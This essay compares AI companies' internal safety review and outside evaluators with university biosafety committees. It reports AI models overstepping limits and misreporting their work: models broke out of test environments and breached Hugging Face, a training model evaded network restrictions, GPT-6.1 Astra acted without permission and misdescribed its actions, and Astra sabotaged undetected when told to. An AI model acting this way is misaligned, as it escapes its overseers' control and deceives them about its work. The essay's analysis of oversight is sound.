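Biosafety committees and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both rely on information from inside the institution, and an applicant can leave things out. OpenAI's original framework partly addressed this by having a specialist preparedness team test models and report to the group (OpenAI). These testers do not necessarily build the models they test, so their position is closer to a biosafety officer's than to an applicant's, but they still work for the company that wants to sell the model. The group may ask for an independent expert opinion but doesn't have to.

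Employee equity is probably the most important difference between OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a biosafety committee. NIH bars committee members from reviewing projects in which they have a direct financial interest. The same rule might disqualify nearly the whole group at OpenAI, where employees commonly hold equity. The decision-making section of OpenAI's framework has no rule on recusal.

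Equity can also make people careful, since a disaster might ruin the company, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a launch would add $1 million to the value of a member's shares if it went well, but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would instead reduce their value by $5 million. The member's expected gain would be about $994,000. If the catastrophe would cost everyone else $300 billion, the expected cost to the public would be $300 million. A conscientious member could still vote against the launch, but would have a strong financial interest in approving it.

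The effect of hierarchy depends on the chief executive. A tenured professor can oppose the dean without losing a job, while a member of OpenAI's group may need an executive who wants the launch to reappoint them next year. But professors can also use their independence to resist a committee, as Zach Adelman found at Virginia Tech, whereas a chief executive who cares about safety can order a research team to comply. Company review is therefore likely to be about as strict as the chief executive wants, while university review is likely to be less predictable.

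The effect of the group's advisory role on its members is less clear. They may speak more freely because someone else takes the blame for delaying a product, or they may not bother to object if they expect leadership to go ahead anyway.

The small number of decisions has mixed effects too. The group can spend far longer on a model than a biosafety committee can on each protocol, and members have fewer chances to trade favours. But each delay costs far more than holding up one laboratory, and a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. (There are also too few decisions to calculate a meaningful refusal rate.)

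The framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the version of the framework that introduced this clause. The conditions are fairly demanding, but the people who would judge whether OpenAI had met them would also benefit from the exception.

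### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, as part of Bing, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

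In this test, as in Gary Splitter's unapproved experiments at Wisconsin, somebody clearly bypassed a review board, but that is weak evidence that the board's members deferred. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it learned of the test. That would be closer to deference, but no record of the board's discussions is public, and the members may have had good reasons to think the product was safe enough.

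The case is only indirectly relevant to the Safety Advisory Group, a different body that OpenAI set up later, but it suggests that a company can skip an internal review without outsiders finding out for a long time. Edward Hammond could request minutes, but in this case the public depended on a former employee who was willing to talk.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI announced at least five delays or restrictions in 2026. It attributed each one to the company as a whole, so the table does not list who made each decision.

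| Decision | Who or what raised the concern | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Paused internal access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use | After the failures |
| Paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach | After the incident |
| Restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then access to it | Internal tests and expert assessments | Before any reported incident with Astra |
| Halted training of its most capable models | Automated monitoring | After an incident |
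| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Before release |

In the first and smallest case, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways its pre-launch tests had missed. OpenAI cut off employees' access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Such failures are a problem for any reviewer who relies on test reports, because even a diligent group could have read every page about this model and found nothing wrong.

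### Pauses after incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. It disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its largest planned run stayed on hold for another ten days.

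Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that the company imposed strict controls to fix vulnerabilities exposed by the breach. The system card is more convincing because it is more specific, and because a company has an obvious reason to tell reporters that it is acting out of foresight.

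The breach happened during an evaluation, and the group's main reviews come before deployment. The framework allows OpenAI to review a model earlier if it might be dangerous during development, but no announcement mentions anyone asking the group to assess this test. The group may never have had a chance to review it, like Texas A&M's biosafety committee with the aerosol experiment. OpenAI said it would revise the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment, which should help if the group's reviews also move earlier.

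OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test was easy because the engineers knew what they were trying to catch, but even a much later alert would have come before the breach.

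On 20 September, soon after the new system was in place, a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

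That was slow by the company's own standard. In August OpenAI had said that when the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. They may have struggled to work out what the model had done, or to shut down the run once they knew.

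The 30-minute rule is still a good one because it makes stopping the default. An engineer who wants a run to continue has to show that it is safe, so the person on duty can stop it without winning an argument with a more senior colleague. OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This removes most of the technical delay, but somebody still has to give the order, and interrupting an expensive training run is uncomfortable for a junior employee.

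After the September incident, OpenAI also halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt to training and evaluation lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. Stopping this work must have been expensive, and it is some evidence that people at OpenAI can say no. But both of the large pauses followed incidents, when the case for stopping was strongest, so they are weak evidence of whether a reviewer could have persuaded the company to stop beforehand.

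### Four weeks from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of review in advance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acted on a warning from its own testers, before it had proof, and told the public within a day. No biosafety committee in the earlier cases did anything comparable so quickly.

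For Critical cyber capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met those requirements, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold.

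Whether this was the promised halt depends on whether the new requirements counted as a Critical standard. The 2025 framework gave examples of safeguards only for the High threshold, and said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. OpenAI was therefore working out what safety at this level required when its product was already finished or nearly finished. A biosafety committee would be in the same position if it were still writing the containment rules for an experiment that the investigator was ready to begin.

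On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems.

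On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers. A biosafety committee would call this an approval with conditions, and such conditions tend to loosen. OpenAI planned to offer the model within weeks to all approved customers of its program for advanced security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Wider access may be justified, since the company's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser that defenders could then fix.

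OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing Astra. It refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

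OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when testers told it to try. Six days after the release, the company revised the system card to caution that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's more favorable results on whether Astra stays within its instructions, because the tests were different.

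Given this evidence, a careful reviewer could have supported a restricted release or wanted another month. It would be useful to know whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group wanted the extra month, but in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither the group nor the board's safety committee. Under the framework, the group should have assessed Astra's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate should have made the decision. That is probably what happened, but it is an inference from the rules, as the posts do not separate the advice from the decision.

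OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative, and OpenAI was claiming that Astra surpassed its rival Anthropic's best models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a good sign. In her view, pacing development means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios cautioned that nothing guaranteed they would. Twenty-seven days may have been enough for Astra, but the public has only OpenAI's word that it chose the release date because of the safeguards.

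### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests it sometimes continued without asking permission and described its actions inaccurately. It was also less inclined than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that persists past obstacles may also push past a limit it should respect.

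OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest thing to a refusal in its record. The company's own safety tests found the problem, and OpenAI held the model back before any reported incident involving it. A different model had reached the public chatbot eight days earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, indicates that the company was still holding GPT-6.1 Astra back.

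The reports do not establish who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but it could have been made by the safety team, by chief executive Sam Altman, or by executives acting on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. In the November post, OpenAI said only that staff may review such determinations with the group, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. That is weaker than the 2025 framework, in which the group reviews every release the policy covers, though "may" could just be loose wording in a public summary.

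The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the view that OpenAI's internal review is a rubber stamp, but it would be stronger evidence if refusing had been harder. The model was an update, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that its models had accessed government websites during testing, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) noted that Altman had just joined calls for slower development. Releasing a model with known problems that week would have been embarrassing, so even executives who cared little about safety might have decided to wait.

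A harder test would be a case where the group advised against launching a flagship model that executives badly wanted to release. No such case is public. Perhaps it has never happened, because staff fix the problems first, as they seem to do at Texas A&M. It could also have happened without outsiders finding out, since OpenAI has not committed to announcing when leadership rejects the group's advice.

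Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. Richard Ebright makes a similar complaint about universities that assess their own research. Stricter reviewers would not fully resolve either complaint. Even if every member of the Safety Advisory Group had opposed GPT-6.1 Astra, the chief executive could still have released it, and only the board could have reversed the release decision.

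## Internal review at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the turn to outside evaluators

In October 2025 Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of how dangerous one of its models was. It also published a review of the assessment by some of its own employees, who had not settled all their disagreements with the people who wrote it. A year later the company gave staff from an outside group office space, laptops and access to its internal systems. Anthropic's example therefore shows more about how a company reviews itself than OpenAI's announcements do, although Anthropic has still withheld a great deal.

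### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023 and often revised since. The policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the company must do when a model reaches one. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries it out. Under the policy as it stood in May 2025, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need their consent.

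The Trust is probably the nearest thing at any AI company to the outside members of a biosafety committee. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and they elect some of its directors. Under revisions made in 2026, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds when other companies already have similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects (both changes are in the list of revisions in Anthropic, 2026).

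The same rewrite weakened the policy in another way. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the rewrite abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. But a duty to pause is much more useful to an internal reviewer than a freedom to pause, because the reviewer can point to the rule instead of having to persuade the chief executive that a pause is appropriate.

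Anthropic can also change the rules its reviewers apply. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects its more dangerous models from theft, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Both changes may have been sensible, but a biosafety committee cannot change the rules it applies. Wisconsin's committee, for example, could misread the containment rule for Ebola DNA but had no power to rewrite the NIH Guidelines before the vote.

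In February 2026, Anthropic widened the channels employees can use to report that they think the company has broken its policy, and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route may be more valuable, because a junior researcher with a vague worry is unlikely to file a formal complaint against a senior colleague.

### Two reviews of one report

The 2025 assessment dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative, such as undermining the research of the company that runs it. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. At Anthropic's request, two groups reviewed the assessment: its Alignment Stress-Testing team, employees who look for holes in the company's safety arguments, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced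 AI models.

Anthropic published both reviews, and the report's main authors responded openly. They largely agreed with the reviews and listed possible improvements in an appendix, but did not endorse every concern. Anthropic acknowledged that more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

Nothing comparable has come to light from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and few biosafety committees have so deliberately made a colleague's objections public. At Wisconsin, Thomas Jeffries had to take his to a newspaper. However, little depended on the outcome of Anthropic's exercise, because an employee could criticize it without delaying a product. Anthropic (2025) described it as a pilot and had already determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold that would have required such a report.

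Comparing an inside team's review with an outside team's could help detect deference, much as sending a biosafety protocol to a second university's committee could. The 2025 reviews can't support that comparison because METR saw a draft of the internal review as well as the unredacted report. Seeing the draft probably improved METR's review, but it makes any agreement between the two teams weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic could easily fix this by having the outside reviewers write down their conclusions before they read the internal ones.

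METR also acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. A biosafety committee that relies on the investigator's own protocol has the same weakness.

The next review, by METR, appeared on 12 March 2026, after the decision it concerned. Anthropic had announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a sabotage report on the model at the same time. METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version of the report, another draft from the Stress-Testing team and answers to more than two dozen questions.

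Anthropic revised the report and sent METR the new draft on 3 March. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the old and new versions and explained how they differed. The same happened that spring with a broader risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence on automated research, but recommended better surveys of employees' use of the models, with larger samples and more precise answer options. The reviews improved the documents, but there is no sign that either one altered a release, which would have been difficult for a review published a month after the announcement.

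### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A more serious disagreement arose over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, part of which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

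In its public report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version that METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

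METR's reviewers agreed, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

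A second METR study, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't settle whether the company had crossed its threshold, because the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributed only a majority of the acceleration to AI, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If progress had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' study, thought the same evidence showed that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

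When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the result depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic's employees gave it to Anthropic, at least in public. But the private report shows that someone at the company wrote down the uncertainty and showed it to an outside reviewer. The failure looks more like secrecy than deference, since employees expressed their doubt internally but the company did not make it public. It is not known who chose the public wording, or why.

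Readers can't check METR's figures very well either. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made the study harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

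His first reason is one that any company could give for almost any redaction. His second is a real safety argument, much like the case for hiding the location of a dangerous pathogen. Both reasons apply to the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Edward Hammond, by contrast, often couldn't find out whether the minutes he wanted existed.

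### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, divides internal review among several councils. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, when a model reached an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, a response plan went for approval to corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) named Shane Legg, a co-founder, as head of the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

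These councils had an advantage over OpenAI's group because the framework had them approve a plan as well as give advice. Their leaders were also senior enough to refuse a research team without worrying much about their own careers. But that seniority was also a weakness, because a chief operating officer is responsible for the company's success as well as its caution. It was also not obvious from the framework which of the three councils would have the final word if they disagreed.

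None of this shows how often the councils have delayed or refused anything. A list of councils, like a roster of biosafety committee members, doesn't establish whether they are active or idle.

Google has accepted some outside scrutiny. In February and March 2026 it joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a METR pilot that assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company let the evaluators use its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). With a few exceptions that METR identified, the report's redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. The November study of Anthropic was very different in this respect, perhaps because it covered research speed, which competitors most want to know about.

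### Evaluators with desks at the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models were trained as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

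By 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the access of the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing:

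| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an internal risk team sees | Similar rights to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous one. But if Anthropic blocked an unfavourable review under the first tier, outsiders might never learn it existed, and the published reviews would be more favourable overall than the full set. Anthropic planned to consider giving SecureBio more freedom later. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy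 Accenture.

Anthropic chooses its evaluators, though the Trust's power to approve reviewers of risk reports limits that choice somewhat. METR takes no payment from the companies and relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research. Anthropic could stop working with an evaluator it found too strict, just as a clinic could with a hired biosafety committee. Donations would protect METR's budget if that happened, but its work could still suffer.

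Amodei described the evaluators' job as verifying, reporting and assessing, which does not include giving permission. He cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors work for agencies that can give a bank orders. METR's main power is to publish something embarrassing, so the right to publish matters far more to it than to a regulator. Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could release, according to Reuters.

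OpenAI was slower to turn to outside evaluators. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and announced that it was completing contracts with outside assessors, according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

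Even if the employees did mishandle confidential material, the dismissals could discourage others from talking to evaluators. Evaluators need those conversations because, even with access to every document, they may not know which one to open, and the person who knows is usually an employee. METR had proposed on 14 October that companies let it interview staff in private. For an embedded team, private interviews could matter more than another tier of access.

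### An accord and a state law

On 29 September the leaders of several AI companies joined President Trump in a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. They included Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, NDTV Profit reported. The accord could spread outside review to companies that would not otherwise have tried it, but nobody can enforce it in court. CNBC noted that it was still undecided, in the wider push for evaluators, who would fund them, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

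A company could therefore keep its promise by giving six people access to almost everything, or by having a small contractor read a summary. It could also abandon the promise, much as companies left the NIH register after Hammond pressed them for meeting minutes.

Illinois law SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. This legal duty would make it much harder for a company to drop its auditor after a bad report. But an annual audit is slow compared with the 27 days OpenAI took to go from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to releasing it. Expecting an audit might make executives more careful, but by the time an auditor examined whether the company had followed its own procedure, the model would have been in use for months.

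Anthropic supported SB 315 and has since asked for stronger federal rules. In the summer of 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, as in aircraft certification, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. None of the other remedies would give anyone outside the company the power to block a model.

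The details may be less demanding. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Such a law could weaken state laws like Illinois's before they had been tried. Amodei replied to Calvin at length, and by November he was opposing broad federal override of state laws, as thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself.

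### Insiders or outsiders?

The best argument for insiders is that they know more. Hatheway (2026) argues for independent oversight in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, but concedes that most of the researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is also in private hands. Anthropic says it can't make everything public because some of the information could help malicious people or competitors. Employees can also raise a problem while a model is still in training, before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

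Wisconsin's biosafety committee had the same difficulty with Yoshihiro Kawaoka's Ebola DNA, and an uninformed outsider would have done no better. But embedding outside evaluators in a company is meant to narrow this gap in knowledge. If METR's staff can see what the internal risk team sees, insiders' remaining advantage is mostly experience, and evaluators who stay long enough will gain some of that.

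Hatheway argues for using outsiders because other high-stakes industries do not let companies judge their own risks. Her example is the pharmaceutical industry, where drug companies run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The example supports a slightly different conclusion from hers, because drug companies still do most of the testing. The FDA's essential role is to set the rules and decide whether the results are good enough. AI companies have so far invited outsiders to help with the testing but still make that decision themselves.

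The financial argument for using outside evaluators at Anthropic is stronger than it was a year ago. In November 2026 the company was preparing for its initial public offering, which could be the largest in history. Employees who hold shares have an interest in avoiding a damaging announcement just before the offering. That same month, METR published its finding that the August report had understated the acceleration.

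Some critics doubt that METR is an outsider. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had worked with Amodei and held an early position on Anthropic's Trust. According to Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026), METR's leaders have professional or family ties to Christiano, and some donors in the same circle have also invested in Anthropic. The article is a partisan attack, and METR denies that these connections compromise it. The personal ties still deserve serious attention, because METR's staff, like many outside members of biosafety committees, may belong to the same profession as the people they review even if they are independent of the institution.

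METR's November findings are some evidence that it does not simply defer to Anthropic, but that evidence is weaker than it first appears. The findings contradicted one of the company's reports but largely agreed with Amodei, its chief executive, who had already been warning publicly that AI was accelerating its own development. A better test would be what METR did, and how Anthropic responded, if the evaluators concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell.

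Another difficulty is the size of the evaluation team. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents, though he still preferred the arrangement to having none (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is probably right that six people can't examine everything, but they could examine a few decisions thoroughly, and Anthropic's staff would be more careful if they did not know which decisions would be examined. The evaluators would have to choose those decisions themselves.

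They would also have to choose early. METR's review of the August report appeared 113 days after the date of the models it assessed, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. An embedded team could object before a launch, but the chief executive would decide whether to act on the objections, unless the company had agreed in advance to wait until it had answered them.
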